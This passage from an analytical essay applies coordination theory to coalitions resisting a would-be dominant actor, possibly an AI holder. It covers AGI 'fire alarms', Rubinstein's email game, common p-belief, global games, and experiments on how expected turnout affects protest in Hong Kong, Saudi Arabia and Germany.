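Yudkowsky attributes this to embarrassment. People try to look calm while they check how others are reacting, so they see only other people trying to look calm. In a reply to Yudkowsky, Katja Grace (2021), a researcher at AI Impacts, writes that Latané and Darley preferred a different explanation, that people with relaxed companions didn't interpret the smoke as dangerous at all. Students who hadn't reported it said they had rejected the idea of a fire. Many took the smoke for steam or air-conditioning vapour, and two thought it was a "truth gas" to make them answer the questionnaire honestly. Almost all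 claimed to have paid little attention to the others.

Grace notes that someone who wanted to avoid looking scared might also talk themselves out of seeing a fire. But she also cites an earlier result that embarrassment doesn't explain well. Latané and Darley found that people responded less to an emergency when others could see it too, even if those others couldn't see how they responded.

The experiment doesn't involve a threshold, because a student could report the smoke without anyone's help. The student's choice is more like a government deciding whether to call something a threat than deciding whether to resist it. Eight groups is also a small sample, and, as Grace points out, the calm groups were right, since there was no fire.

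### Does advanced AI have a fire alarm?

Yudkowsky observes that people who hesitate over smoke under a door will leave when they hear a fire alarm, even though the alarm is weaker evidence of a fire. He thinks the alarm works by creating common knowledge that there is a fire, so nobody will look foolish for leaving. He claims that no event will create similar common knowledge about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human mental abilities.

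Yudkowsky argues that even insiders misjudge how close a technology is. Wilbur Wright said in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, and helped to achieve it two years later. The physicist Enrico Fermi was 90% confident in 1939 that a uranium chain reaction was impossible, and oversaw the first one three years later. Sceptics can also explain away each milestone. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, people could conclude that chess was easier than they had thought. Leading researchers say they will believe AGI is near when they can see how to build it with current tools, which Yudkowsky thinks will be far too late. He concludes that people who are waiting for an alarm should act on the warning signs they can already see.

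*What is an "AGI fire alarm"?* suggests that a gold medal in the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people widely agreed on what it meant. In July 2025, OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced that their systems had reached gold-medal level. But people hadn't widely agreed beforehand on what this would mean, so the announcements didn't settle how close AGI is.

Grace accepts about half of Yudkowsky's essay but thinks he is wrong about alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people stayed in the room with actors while a fire alarm rang. She suspects that when people do leave, it is often because the noise is unbearable, someone in authority expects it, or the alarm woke them up. If people sometimes ignore alarms, hearing one can't make it common knowledge that leaving is respectable.

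In her view, concern usually builds gradually. Someone asks whether anyone else can smell something, someone else gets up to look, and each step makes the next less embarrassing. Her example is the ozone layer. Several countries banned ozone-depleting chemicals after a 1976 report by the US National Academy of Sciences, but smaller groups had already been worried and investigating. She therefore advises people to weigh the evidence as it arrives and correct for their tendency to look relaxed, rather than rush into action just because no alarm is coming. She admits that this gradual process is not obviously adequate for AI.

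Grace seems right that alarm can spread without a single dramatic event. But Yudkowsky's point still applies when people must act together, because a coalition member can watch concern rise for years without learning whether the others will act now.

### When the danger is an actor

Yudkowsky's argument depends on people not knowing which signs of AGI to trust, because nobody has seen it arrive before. People have seen many bids for power, and a ruler arresting judges is a clearer sign than a computer winning at chess. But an aspiring dominant actor, unlike smoke, can keep each step ambiguous and punish the first government that complains. The students in the smoke-filled room risked only looking silly, whereas a government could lose its trade or its security. Kuran's model therefore fits this danger better than the smoke-filled room does, and making it socially acceptable to voice alarm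 wouldn't be enough to get governments to act.

Grace observes that concerns often become signs of political allegiance, and then half the people are embarrassed to voice them and the other half are embarrassed not to. An aspiring dominant actor will probably have friends and enemies from the start. By Lohmann's reasoning, governments should learn little when one of its old enemies warns about it and much more when one of its friends does.

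A gradual build-up of concern is also riskier when the actor grows stronger in the meantime. In the five-member game, a 45% chance of each partner resisting was just enough. If the actor grows strong enough during the delay that stopping it takes four resisters instead of three, the same 45% gives only a 24% chance of success.

Grace's most useful point for a coalition may be that people can set up fire alarms long before an emergency. Writing a cautious rule that early doesn't make anyone look frightened, and people can later follow the rule without looking frightened either. Governments could likewise agree on what would count as an alarm before anyone is accused. But a dormitory alarm works partly because the university can punish students who stay inside. Governments have no such authority above them, so they would have to punish each other, which is another coordination problem.

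## How much common knowledge is enough?

Even if governments agree on an alarm in advance, each must still judge whether the others have heard it and will act. Messages get lost and officials misread them, so governments usually can't achieve strict common knowledge. A coalition can act on less, but sending more and more confirmations is a bad way to reach the level it needs.

### The electronic mail game

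Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that two players can confirm a fact to each other many times and still be far from common knowledge of it. Morris and Shin's *Approximate Common Knowledge and Co-ordination* (1996) retells his game with two generals. The game works the same way with two AI holders, A and B, who can stop an aspiring dominant actor only if both resist and the actor is vulnerable.

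Suppose there is an 80% chance that the actor is vulnerable, and only A can find out. If the actor is vulnerable, A's computer automatically emails B's. B's computer confirms, A's confirms the confirmation, and so on until an email gets lost. Each email has a 1% chance of getting lost, so when the actor is vulnerable, at least ten emails arrive about nine times out of ten. As before, each holder resists only if it puts the chance of success at 60% or more.

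If B receives nothing, either the actor isn't vulnerable or the first email got lost. The first explanation is far more likely (96%), so B stays out.

Suppose A has sent its email and received no reply. Either A's email or B's reply got lost, and these are almost equally likely, so A puts the chance that B got the email at just under 50%. If B didn't get it, B will stay out. The chance that B joins is therefore below the 60% A needs, so A stays out even though it knows the actor is vulnerable.

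B is in the same position if it gets the first email, replies and hears nothing more. It thinks there is slightly less than a 50% chance that A got the reply, and it has worked out that A stays out without one. Whoever is waiting can never tell whether its last email or the reply to it went missing, so the same argument applies however many emails get through, and A and B could exchange a hundred and still do nothing.

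The chance that the other side got the last email stays just under a half even if the emails become more reliable, so greater reliability doesn't help. Reducing what holders lose by resisting would help, because they would then need less confidence to resist. If each holder needed only 40% confidence, A could resist without a reply, and B could resist as soon as it got the first email.

Morris and Shin's remedy is to stop confirming. If A sends a single email and B isn't expected to reply, A is 99% sure that B got it, and both can resist. The confirmations did harm because A expected a reply and took its absence as bad news. Without them, A would resist even if 40% of emails got lost. Both staying out is still stable, though, so each also has to expect the other to act on the email. Morris and Shin blame the original failure on an "artificial and foolish" way of communicating, which seems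 fair. But *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to larger groups whose members meet publicly but never all together, and governments often consult this way.

It also helps to penalize a holder that stays out while its partner resists. So far, such a holder loses nothing. If a treaty made it lose 0.6 as well, each holder would need only 37.5% confidence, and the endless confirmations would no longer keep them from resisting. Morris and Shin's general result for games like this guarantees that, with these payoffs and a 5% chance that the actor isn't vulnerable, A and B have an equilibrium in which they resist together at least 87.5% of the time, however they communicate. Somebody would have to enforce the treaty, though.

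Doubts about timing can also stop a coalition. In another of Morris and Shin's examples, a message always arrives, either at once or slightly late, but neither general knows which. Each general would rather start slightly late than fight alone, so each plans to wait until the other has probably begun, and neither ever starts. The generals have no synchronised clocks, but governments can avoid this problem by naming a date.

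### Common p-belief

The single email works because it produces an approximation to common knowledge called common p-belief. A person p-believes something if they think its probability is at least p. *Approximate common knowledge revisited* (Morris 1999) defines a fact as common p-belief if everyone p-believes it, everyone p-believes that everyone p-believes it, and so on.

Nobody has to check this infinite list. Monderer and Samet (1989) proved in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* that it is enough to find an event with two properties: whenever it happens, everyone thinks it at least p likely that it has happened, and everyone thinks the fact in question at least p likely. The arrival of A's single email qualifies with p at 99%, because B knows the email arrived, A is 99% sure that it did, and both know that the actor is vulnerable. With endless confirmations, by contrast,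 the actor's vulnerability never becomes even common 50%-belief.

Common p-belief can sustain any outcome that is strictly stable under common knowledge, provided p is close enough to 1. In the coalition game, p can be well below 1. Suppose the inspector from the earlier example broadcasts genuine proof to all five members, but each has only a 45% chance of receiving it. By the earlier calculation, a member that receives it is 61% sure that at least two others did, so everyone who receives it can resist. The coalition would still fail about 59% of the time, because fewer than three members would receive the proof. A member that has the proof sees better odds because it already knows that one of the three needed has it. The inspector's separate letters failed because recipients thought each of the others had only a 30% chance of getting one. The letters would have worked if everyone had known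 that the chance was 45%.

But A must still be 60% sure after taking every doubt into account. If A is 60% sure that the proof is genuine and 60% sure that B believes it, A may be only 20% sure that both are true. To guarantee 60% for the two together, A needs to be 80% sure of each. So common 80%-belief that the actor is vulnerable is always enough for A and B to resist, but common 60%-belief may not be.

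Diplomats who check beliefs one at a time (A believes a fact, A believes that B believes it, A believes that B believes that A believes it) could easily overlook a lack of common belief. Morris constructs cases in which both players almost always hold every belief in such a chain with 99% confidence, yet the fact is never even common 51%-belief. This is possible because a person can be very sure of each of many statements without being sure that they are all true.

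Common p-belief also works less well when members must choose how strongly to respond. In an example from Morris and Shin, two people each pick a point between 0 and 1. They want to pick the same point, ideally 0 in one situation and 1 in the other, but one of them relies on a forecast that is occasionally wrong. In a coalition, 0 could be a mild sanction for a mild threat and 1 a severe sanction for a severe one. If each member thinks there is a 10% chance that its partner has misjudged the threat, it will hedge by choosing 0.1 and 0.9. Its partner, expecting this, will choose 0.18 and 0.82. The adjustments continue until each member responds to both threats in the same way. This happens unless the forecast is perfect. But the example assumes that a member cares about its own choice only because of how far it is from its partner's. A member that also cared about getting its own response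 right would still respond more strongly to a severe threat. Even so, the result is a reason to prefer a few fixed responses to a finely graded scale.

### Private signals and the cutoff

A coalition can choose how its members communicate, but it has less control over what they learn about a rival. Each government has its own sources, which are slightly wrong in their own way. The economists Carlsson and van Damme introduced global games in 1993 to study this situation, in which each player sees the truth with a small private error.

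In *Global Games*, Morris and Shin (2000) work through Carlsson and van Damme's example, in which two players decide whether to invest. A player who invests gets θ if the other also invests and θ − 1 if not, and a player who stays out gets 0. A player should always invest if θ is above 1 and never if it is below 0. In between, if both players know θ, both investing and both staying out are stable.

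With small private errors, only one outcome is possible. A player who sees a number just above 0 thinks there is nearly a 50% chance that the other saw a number below 0 and will stay out. The risk of investing alone outweighs the tiny gain from investing together, so this player stays out too. That gives players who see slightly higher numbers more reason to stay out, and the same reasoning applies to higher and higher numbers up to 0.5. Similarly, a player who sees a number just below 1 thinks there is about a 50% chance or more that the other will invest, so this player invests, and the reasoning continues downwards to 0.5. Each player therefore invests after seeing a number above 0.5 and stays out after seeing one below it, however small the errors are.

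The same method solves the regime-change game. The payoffs are the same as before, where θ is the actor's strength (the share of members that must resist to bring it down) and t is the cost of resisting. There are so many members that no single one affects the outcome, and before receiving any reports they consider every value of θ equally likely. Each member's report is θ plus a random error drawn from a bell curve with precision β, so the typical error is 1/√β.

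Suppose members resist if their signal is below some value x\*. Write Φ(z) for the share of a bell curve that lies below z standard deviations from its centre. When the actor's true strength is θ, the share of members resisting is Φ(√β(x\* − θ)). The strongest actor that still falls has a strength θ\* exactly equal to the share that resists it, so

Φ(√β(x\* − θ\*)) = θ\*.

A member whose signal is exactly x\* must be indifferent between resisting and staying out, so it must think the chance that the actor falls is exactly t:

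Φ(√β(θ\* − x\*)) = t.

The expressions inside the two brackets differ only in sign, so the two values of Φ add up to 1, which gives θ\* = 1 − t.

The same result follows more quickly from the beliefs of a member at the cutoff. This member doesn't know whether its signal is high or low compared with everyone else's, so it considers every share of others resisting, from 0 to 1, equally likely. The chance that this share reaches θ is 1 − θ, and the member is indifferent when that chance equals t.

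With t at 0.6, the cutoff is 0.4. If the typical error is 0.1, members resist when they see a strength below about 0.375, with these results:

| Actor's strength | Share that resists | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 96% | falls |
| 0.3 | 77% | falls |
| 0.4 | 40% | just falls |
| 0.5 | 11% | survives |
| 0.6 | 1% | survives |

If all the members resisted, they could bring down any actor with a strength up to 1. Better private intelligence doesn't help them get closer to that limit, because β has dropped out of the formula for θ\*. Lowering the cost of resistance does help. If allies covered a third of it, t would fall to 0.4 and the members would bring down actors with a strength up to 0.6.

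The 0.4 doesn't carry over directly to the five-member game, where each member is a fifth of the coalition. A member at the cutoff there would think every number of partners from zero to four was equally likely. It would put the chance of at least two at exactly 60%, so it could either join or stay out.

### Adding a public signal

Now suppose that every member also sees the same public report, which puts the actor's strength at y, with precision α. Members combine the report with their private signals. The two conditions above then lead to

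(α/√β)(θ\* − y) − Φ⁻¹(θ\*) = √(1 + α/β) Φ⁻¹(t),

where Φ⁻¹ reverses Φ. As θ\* increases, the first term on the left rises at a rate of α/√β. Φ⁻¹(θ\*) rises at a rate of at least √(2π), which is about 2.5. If α/√β is no more than √(2π), the left side only ever falls, so just one cutoff solves the equation. If α/√β > √(2π), the left side falls, rises and falls again, and for some values of y three cutoffs solve it. Morris and Shin derive a similar condition for the investment game.

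The public report doesn't have to be very accurate for several outcomes to be possible. If the typical private error is 0.1, a typical public error below about 0.2 is enough. Suppose both errors are 0.1 and the actor's reported strength is 0.5. In one stable outcome, almost nobody resists. In another, almost everybody does, which brings down nearly any actor weaker than 1. The third solution is a cutoff of 0.55. If the reported strength is instead above about 0.75, hardly anyone resists, and if it is below about 0.18, nearly everyone does.

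Public information makes joint action possible without guaranteeing it. Private information makes behaviour easier to predict, but it can rule out joint action against a strong actor. If every member in this example improved its own intelligence until the typical private error was 0.02, only one outcome would remain, with a cutoff of 0.19. Five governments that each spent heavily on spying could therefore be less able to act together than if they had relied on a rougher shared report.

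A public report can have a large effect even when only one outcome is possible. Suppose the typical private error is 0.1 and the typical public error is about 0.22. If the report changes from 0.4 to 0.3, each member's estimate of the actor's strength falls by less than 0.02, but the cutoff rises from 0.36 to 0.70. Members respond to what they learn from the report about everyone else's beliefs as well as about the actor. Morris and Shin offer this as an explanation for why financial markets seem to overreact when central bankers state the obvious.

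Public information can also come from what people do. *A global game of diplomacy* (Malis and Smith, 2019) models a foreign leader who has private information about a regime and decides whether to visit it. The leader gains a concession if the regime survives and loses reputation if it falls, so the leader visits only if they expect the regime to last. If the leader is very well informed, the only stable outcome is that citizens follow the leader's lead, whereas an equally precise public report could lead to either mass rebellion or none. Malis and Smith mention that the United States supported the Somoza regime in Nicaragua covertly until its fall in 1979 but stopped top-level visits after 1973. By the same logic, a well-informed government that publicly supported an aspiring dominant actor could discourage a whole coalition from opposing it.

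Failed resistance also tells people about the regime's strength. In the repeated game that Angeletos and colleagues study, some people attack in the first period however strong the regime is. If the regime survives, everyone learns that it was strong enough to withstand that attack. If no new information arrives, nobody attacks again. But new private information can make another attack possible without making it certain, so calm periods can alternate with periods in which a large attack might happen at any time.

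These models are hard to apply because their predictions depend on how precise public signals are compared with private ones. Morris and Shin (2007), in *Common Belief Foundations of Global Games*, list this among the criticisms, along with the objection that nobody knows what the noisy signals are in real life. People can also watch prices or one another's actions, which creates public information that the simplest models leave out. Experiments have to test whether people reason this way.

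### Do personalised media prevent protest?

Murat Ova's August 2026 paper, *Crisis without Collapse*, uses a global game to argue that personalised media protect existing regimes. Someone scrolling a personal feed, unlike someone in a crowded city square, doesn't know what others are seeing. Ova assumes that such feeds leave no public signal of how discontented people are, and concludes that this leads to a "unique no-attack equilibrium", in which no one protests.

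The conclusion doesn't follow from the model. Taking away the public signal does leave only one outcome, but in it the regime falls whenever its strength is below 1 − t. Ova's paper gives this formula and illustrates it with t = 0.5, where half of the regimes with strengths between 0 and 1 would fall. At t = 0.6, those below 0.4 would fall. Some people also attack regimes that survive, such as the 11% who resist an actor of strength 0.5 in the table above. Regimes below the cutoff are worse off with only private signals, because they are sure to fall, whereas under common knowledge they might have survived because everyone expected everyone else to stay at home.

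Ova also writes that the calm would hold "however high the grievance", but greater grievance changes the cutoff. If people valued the regime's fall at 2 instead of 1 while resisting still cost 0.6, they would need only a 30% chance of success, and regimes up to 0.7 would fall.

The model predicts that nobody will attack only under further assumptions. If the harm from resisting were almost as great as the benefit of success, there would be few attacks, since at t = 0.95 only regimes weaker than 0.05 fall. A well-known failed uprising would also deter attacks, as long as nobody learned anything new afterwards. So would a firm shared belief that the regime is strong, like the one created by the public report above 0.75. But an uprising that everyone knows about is a public event, and a shared belief acts like a public signal. Ova would therefore have to assume that personalised feeds hide discontent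 while people still see the same evidence of the regime's strength, such as parades and past crackdowns. That is possible, but the paper doesn't claim it.

The paper also relies on Rubinstein to argue that private messages can't replace public ones. That is true if people keep waiting for confirmations, but in Morris and Shin's version of his model, one private email is enough.

Ova acknowledges that the effect could theoretically go either way, and cites studies which found that social media increased protest in Russia and that mobile phone coverage increased it in Africa during economic downturns. Ova argues that these studies measured access to other people, whereas its own argument is about feeds that show each person something different. That distinction is reasonable, and both effects could be real. But Ova also counts the protests of 2019–24 as support, because only Sri Lanka and Bangladesh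 changed regime among the cases it considers. Huge crowds also protested in Hong Kong, Chile, Lebanon and Iraq. In the model, those protests are failed attacks, which wouldn't have happened in a no-attack outcome.

Losing public signals would thus help some aspiring dominant actors and hurt others. With t at 0.6, it would remove the risk that everyone moves at once against an actor stronger than 0.4, but also the chance that everyone waits when the actor is weaker than that. An actor would gain more from choosing which signals people saw than from the absence of public signals.

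## Do people in experiments and real protests behave as the models say?

Global games and common p-belief describe what careful reasoners would do. Real people may not keep track of what others know about them and may not want to join something just because it is popular. Psychologists have tested how people respond to public and private messages. Economists have changed what people in real protest movements believed about turnout.

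### Public and private messages in the laboratory

In 2014, the psychologists Kyle Thomas, Peter DeScioli, Omar Haque and Steven Pinker published a test of common knowledge using an online game. They paired people as butchers and bakers. Each player could work alone for a small but certain profit, or try to work with the partner, with the butcher making hot dogs and the baker making buns. Working together could pay more, and they varied what players knew about that possible profit.

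| What a player knew | Share who tried to work together |
|---|---|
| That working together would pay more (private knowledge) | about 15% |
| Also that the partner knew this, and in one version that the partner knew the player knew (shared knowledge) | about 50% |
| That a loudspeaker had announced it to both (common knowledge) | about 85% |

According to the Harvard Gazette, the figure for private knowledge stayed at about 15% even when the researchers varied the payoffs or the number of players.

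The loudspeaker made a large difference, but about half of those with only shared knowledge also cooperated. This is harder to explain, because strict reasoning of the kind in the electronic mail game would stop people from cooperating at any level short of common knowledge.

If members of the five-member game behaved like these players, independently of each other, a member's chance of having at least two allies would be 11% with private knowledge, 69% with shared knowledge and 99% with common knowledge. Shared knowledge would be enough for a member that needs a 60% chance. If success required all five members, even common knowledge would not be enough for that member, because the chance that its four partners all cooperate would be 52%.

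We can't tell from the game why the loudspeaker worked. De Freitas and colleagues, who include Pinker, point out that a public signal could trigger coordination without any reasoning about other minds, just as a full moon prompts corals to release their eggs and sperm together. So their 2026 studies tested whether people draw conclusions about other minds from a public event.

In one study, 60 people read stories such as one about two neighbours, Edward and Sally, and a car crash. In the public version, both saw the crash while talking in their garden. In another version, Sally's roommate phoned to tell her about the crash and that Edward had seen it, but Edward didn't know about the call. Readers rated how certain they were that Edward held various beliefs. For public events, their certainty averaged 88 out of 100 that he knew about the event itself, and 76, 74 and 73 for beliefs two, four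 and six levels deep. A belief 18 levels deep seemed justified to 63% of readers in the public version and to 23% in the phone-call version, where it wasn't justified.

The second study used the videos of security guards and a coffee spill, with 57 viewers. When the guards couldn't see each other, viewers still gave ratings of 30 to 36 out of 100 to beliefs about each other that the guards had no reason to hold. (Two of the three researchers made a mistake of this kind themselves while designing the questions, and the third caught it.)

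This habit of reading too much into limited knowledge might explain the 50% in the butcher-and-baker game. A player who treats "she knows that I know" as good enough will cooperate, and the pair does well if both players are equally careless but badly if only one is. But in these studies people only gave their views on fictional characters and didn't have to act on them. Individuals also varied a great deal, and a coalition of five can't rely on averages the way a crowd can. In the first study, the researchers' account explained about 90% of the differences between average ratings but only about 30% of the variation in individual answers.

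### Tipping when people gain by matching

Laboratory tests of cascades also fit the theory fairly well. In 2018, the sociologist Damon Centola and colleagues published an experiment with 194 people in ten online groups. In each round, pairs of people saw a picture of a face and earned money if they gave it the same name. Once a group had settled on a name, the researchers added confederates who always used a different one. The old name survived when the confederates were a small minority and gave way once they made up about a quarter of the group, though in one case the difference between the two outcomes was a single person.

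The confederates played the part of Granovetter's instigators, and the one-person difference resembles the difference between his two crowds of 100. But in the model that Centola's team used, the critical size depends on factors such as how many past encounters people remember, so it need not be a quarter.

In a large laboratory experiment published in 2021, the economists James Andreoni, Nikos Nikiforakis and Simon Siegenthaler used a threshold model to predict whether groups would abandon an established norm. Participants lost money by acting differently from others, while the benefits of abandoning the norm gradually grew. The model's predictions were correct in 96% of cases. Many groups kept the norm after it had become harmful to them. This happened even when participants could set the penalty for nonconformity themselves, because they set it too high. Most groups abandoned the norm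 when the researchers helped them reach a common understanding of the benefits of change. The first people to abandon it tended to be more tolerant of risk and to dislike conformity more.

Dozier had much less success predicting family planning in Korean villages than Andreoni's team had with their experiment, because Andreoni's team set the payoffs and could calculate the thresholds from them. An analyst would have to guess how much a government thinks it would lose by resisting. Both laboratory experiments also paid people to match each other, so they couldn't test whether people in a real political conflict want to match.

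### Correcting people's beliefs about each other

Leonardo Bursztyn and two colleagues ran a test closer to real life in Saudi Arabia, where husbands usually had the final say on whether their wives worked. They surveyed 500 young married men in Riyadh and found that 87% privately thought women should be allowed to work outside the home, but most underestimated how many others agreed. The researchers told half of the men the true level of support in their group, then offered everyone a choice between a gift card and signing their wives up for a job-matching service. Of the men who heard the true figure, 32% chose the service, compared with 23% of those who didn't. Several months later, the wives of men who had heard it were also more likely to have applied and interviewed for a job.

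This fits Kuran's account of preference falsification well. Most of the men privately rejected the norm they were following, and learning each other's views changed what some of them did.

An experiment in Hong Kong also corrected people's beliefs about each other, but its result fits poorly with Kuran's account and with threshold models generally. Cantoni, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Protests as Strategic Games*, studied the pro-democracy march that took place every 1 July. A week before the 2016 march, they emailed all undergraduates at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology to ask whether they planned to march and what percentage of the others in the study planned to. The day before the march, the researchers told a random two thirds of the students the true figure, 17%, and two weeks after the march they asked who had gone. The results cover 1,234 students who had grown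 up in Hong Kong.

Students who had guessed too low responded to the true figure by raising their estimate of how many fellow students would actually march, by about 4.5 percentage points compared with similar students who hadn't heard it. Those who had guessed too high lowered theirs by about 9.5 points. Their own attendance moved in the opposite direction:

| Original guess | Marched after hearing the true figure | Marched without hearing it |
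|---|---|---|
| Too low | 8 of 585 (1.4%) | 10 of 288 (3.5%) |
| Too high | 18 of 248 (7.3%) | 1 of 113 (0.9%) |

Overall, an extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a student's own chance of marching by about half a point.

### Strategic complements and substitutes

Actions are strategic complements if each person gains more from acting when others act too, and strategic substitutes if each person gains less. A telephone is more useful when other people have one, so buying one is a complement. Bringing a cake to a party is a substitute, because an extra cake adds less when other guests have already brought one.

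The cascades in Granovetter's and Kuran's models depend on protest decisions being strategic complements, meaning that each person who joins makes others more likely to join. Standard global games assume this too, and Cantoni's team quote a review's claim that strategic complementarity "characterizes mass protests". If the decisions are substitutes instead, each person who joins makes others more likely to stay at home, and an organiser who announces growing support discourages people who were about to join.

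Cantoni's team trace the older view to the economist Mancur Olson and others. It held that protesters are substitutes, because people would rather free-ride on others' efforts when everyone shares the benefits.

The five-member game can produce either pattern. Suppose resisting lowers a member's payoff by 0.3 instead of 0.6, and success still takes three resisters. If only resisters gain from success, a member joins when it sees at least a 30% chance that two or more others will resist. If bystanders gain just as much, a member's choice affects success only when exactly two others resist, so it joins when it sees at least a 30% chance of that.

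| Chance that each partner resists | Only resisters gain | Everyone gains |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 18% chance of two or more: stays out | 15% chance of exactly two: stays out |
| 50% | 69% chance of two or more: resists | 38% chance of exactly two: resists |
| 80% | 97% chance of two or more: resists | 15% chance of exactly two: stays out |

When everyone gains, growing confidence that the partners will resist first encourages a member to resist and then discourages it. An experiment using the same game would therefore show complements if it raised the expected chance of each partner resisting from 20% to 50%, but substitutes if it raised that chance from 50% to 80%. (At the original cost of 0.6, the member would never resist in the right-hand column, because the chance that exactly two partners resist can't exceed 38% if they decide independently.)

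Cantoni and colleagues conclude that the Hong Kong result rules out models that allow only complements. They accept that the effect could change sign at a different level of turnout, even for the same march, so the result doesn't show that threshold models are always wrong.

The right-hand column can't be the whole explanation, since a single student was unlikely to be decisive in a march of 26,000, though the researchers didn't ask students whether they expected to be. Cantoni's team offer three explanations, with modest evidence for each. Students may have seen a good turnout as a public benefit that others could provide, and more altruistic students were more likely to march. They may have feared a crackdown, because they thought a larger march was more likely both to succeed and to provoke a violent response. Or they may have wanted to impress their friends, which is easier when few people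 march. Students who marched after learning that turnout would be lower than they had thought had more strongly anti-authoritarian friends than marchers who hadn't heard the figure.

The Saudi experiment gave people no comparable reason to free-ride. A man benefited if his wife found work, and he didn't get that benefit when other men's wives did. He also learned what other men approved of, while the Hong Kong students learned how many others planned to protest. A coalition member that hears "most governments privately share your alarm" may therefore react quite differently from one that hears "most governments are going to resist".

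### How solid is the Hong Kong result?

Only 37 of the 1,234 students marched. If three more of the 113 students in the bottom right of the table had gone, that group's attendance would have been 3.5% instead of 0.9%, and the largest effect in the study would have shrunk by about two fifths. Cantoni's team simulated 10,000 random reassignments of the treatment and found that chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as the ones they observed, but the result for students who guessed too low is only marginally significant.

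Two common problems with such experiments would have pushed the result the other way. A high figure would probably have encouraged students to march if they wanted to please the researchers or saw a march's popularity as a sign of a worthwhile cause.

Students might also have lied about whether they had marched. To check their honesty, the researchers used a technique that lets people support a controversial statement without revealing which statement they support. They found no hidden support for Hong Kong's independence, which 47% of students backed openly. But about 39% supported using violence to win political rights when asked this way, compared with 22% who said so openly. Some students were hiding their support for violence, but apparently not for peaceful opposition, so they probably told the truth about joining a peaceful, legal march.

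In *Choosing the Best Incentives for Belief Elicitation*, Canen and Chakraborty (2022) object to how the experiment measured beliefs. Students earned a HK$10 bonus if their guess was within two percentage points of the truth, so their best strategy was to report the figure they thought most likely. But a student deciding whether to march should care about the average of all the possibilities, which can differ from the most likely figure. In their example, a student thinks a turnout of 14% is most likely but sees some chance of a much larger one, so the student's average is 27%. When this student hears a true figure of 17%, the reported guess rises and the average falls. If the student then stays at home, the experiment records the behavior as evidence of substitutes, because the guess rose and the student didn't march. But the student actually expected fewer people and was less willing to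 march, which is what complements predict.

Canen and Chakraborty fitted curves to the students' answers and found that, for over a third of the students, the average would have moved in the opposite direction from their guess. They don't claim to have overturned the result, which would hold if beliefs were symmetrical around the most likely figure.

Their objection seems weaker for students who guessed too high. With beliefs of the shape in their example, the average always lies between the most likely figure and 50%. A student whose most likely figure was 36% would have an average above 36%, so hearing 17% should lower both figures. Yet the effect was largest in this group, with attendance rising from 0.9% to 7.3%. The objection could explain why students who guessed too low became less likely to march, but the evidence for that effect was already weaker.

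### Do other protesters free-ride?

A similar experiment in Germany supports the Hong Kong result. For *Free-Riding for Future*, Jarke-Neuert, Perino and Schwickert (2021) surveyed 1,510 adults in Berlin, Hamburg, Munich and Cologne before and after the global climate strike of 20 September 2019. They told a random two thirds of the adults what share of respondents in their city planned to take part or were leaning towards it. An extra percentage point of expected turnout reduced a person's chance of going by about 0.67 percentage points.

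People who expected a higher turnout were slightly more likely to go. The negative effect appeared only when the researchers looked at changes in belief caused by their own randomised message. Without that message, an observer would have concluded that a bigger expected crowd attracts people. This is a good reason to be cautious about historical cases in which expectations and participation rose together.

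The German study had about 166 marchers, many more than the Hong Kong study, but it has its own weaknesses. The researchers didn't ask about attendance until December, more than two months after the strike. They also paid nothing for accurate guesses, and Canen and Chakraborty argue that without an incentive, researchers can't tell whether people report an average, a most likely figure or something else.

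A third experiment found both patterns at once. In *Group Size and Protest Mobilization across Movements and Countermovements*, Hager, Hensel and colleagues recruited 1,464 supporters of right-wing protests in Berlin and Erfurt and of the left-wing counterprotests. These people had been to five protests on average. The researchers showed each person either a high or a low expert forecast of turnout on each side, such as 10,000 or 5,000 in Berlin.

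A high turnout forecast for their own side made right-wing supporters about 6 percentage points less likely to say they would go, and left-wing supporters about 6 points more likely. Forecasts for the opposing side made no clear difference to either group. These results mostly measure intentions. The researchers asked people to send photographs of themselves at the protest, but few did, and only the left-wing effect was statistically significant in the photograph data.

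The left-wing supporters knew more people who had protested before, had more experience of protesting and were more likely to call protests fun. Their side had concerts and a procession organised by Berlin's club scene, while the right-wing protests had speeches. Left-wing protesters could also expect most of society to approve. These differences might explain why only the right-wing supporters seemed to free-ride. However, the researchers looked for explanations after seeing the results, and four protests are too few to show which difference mattered. If the explanations are right, social ties can outweigh free riding even when everyone shares the benefits.

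Evidence other than surveys leans towards complements, meaning that people are more willing to protest when they expect others to. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues cite a study of protests by Chilean high-school students in 2011. Daily attendance records showed that students were more likely to skip school on national protest days when others in their network did. The same paper also cites research on mobile phones and protest in Africa, where people seemed more willing to take part when their neighbours did. But Cantoni's team point out that such studies can't isolate the effect of expecting a crowd. A friend who goes to a protest also passes on the time and place, and perhaps a new reason to be angry.

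The protesters' aims may explain some of the disagreement. Jarke-Neuert and colleagues describe a theoretical model in which free riding dominates when a movement has modest aims, and coordination dominates when it wants to overthrow the system. Cantoni's team similarly expect substitutes in long-running movements that can win partial victories, under governments that tolerate small protests but may crack down on large ones. They expect complements in a one-off uprising that will either topple the regime or fail completely. Where the authorities will punish any protest, a larger crowd can only make each person safer. This explanation is plausible, but neither experiment tested it, because neither studied an uprising.

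### What could carry over to governments and companies?

The advantage of public messages probably carries over to organisations, because a member with a lot to lose has even more reason to want to know what its partners expect. The size of the advantage may differ, since the 85% comes from strangers in an online game, where a wrong guess cost them part of a small payment. An organisation can also assign staff to work out what its partners know. That should reduce the errors De Freitas and colleagues found, but it could make organisations cooperate less on merely shared knowledge if their analysts reason as strictly as the electronic mail game requires.

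Centola's one-quarter threshold shouldn't be applied to coalitions of governments. His participants risked little by trying a new name and met each other repeatedly, so the confederates had many chances to persuade them. A government that breaks with a stronger power may get only one attempt. It seems safer to apply the more general finding that a group can stay stuck with an arrangement that hurts its members and then change quickly, since this happened in the laboratory even when people could see the costs and benefits clearly.

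Free riding could be a serious problem for a coalition, especially early on, while resisting is still easy. A final attempt to stop a takeover would resemble a one-off uprising, where Cantoni's team expect people to be more willing to join if they think others will. Sanctions, inspections and public protests against an actor's earlier steps are more like the marches in Hong Kong. Such actions happen repeatedly, each can achieve something without settling the outcome, and the actor may tolerate one critic but retaliate against a bloc.

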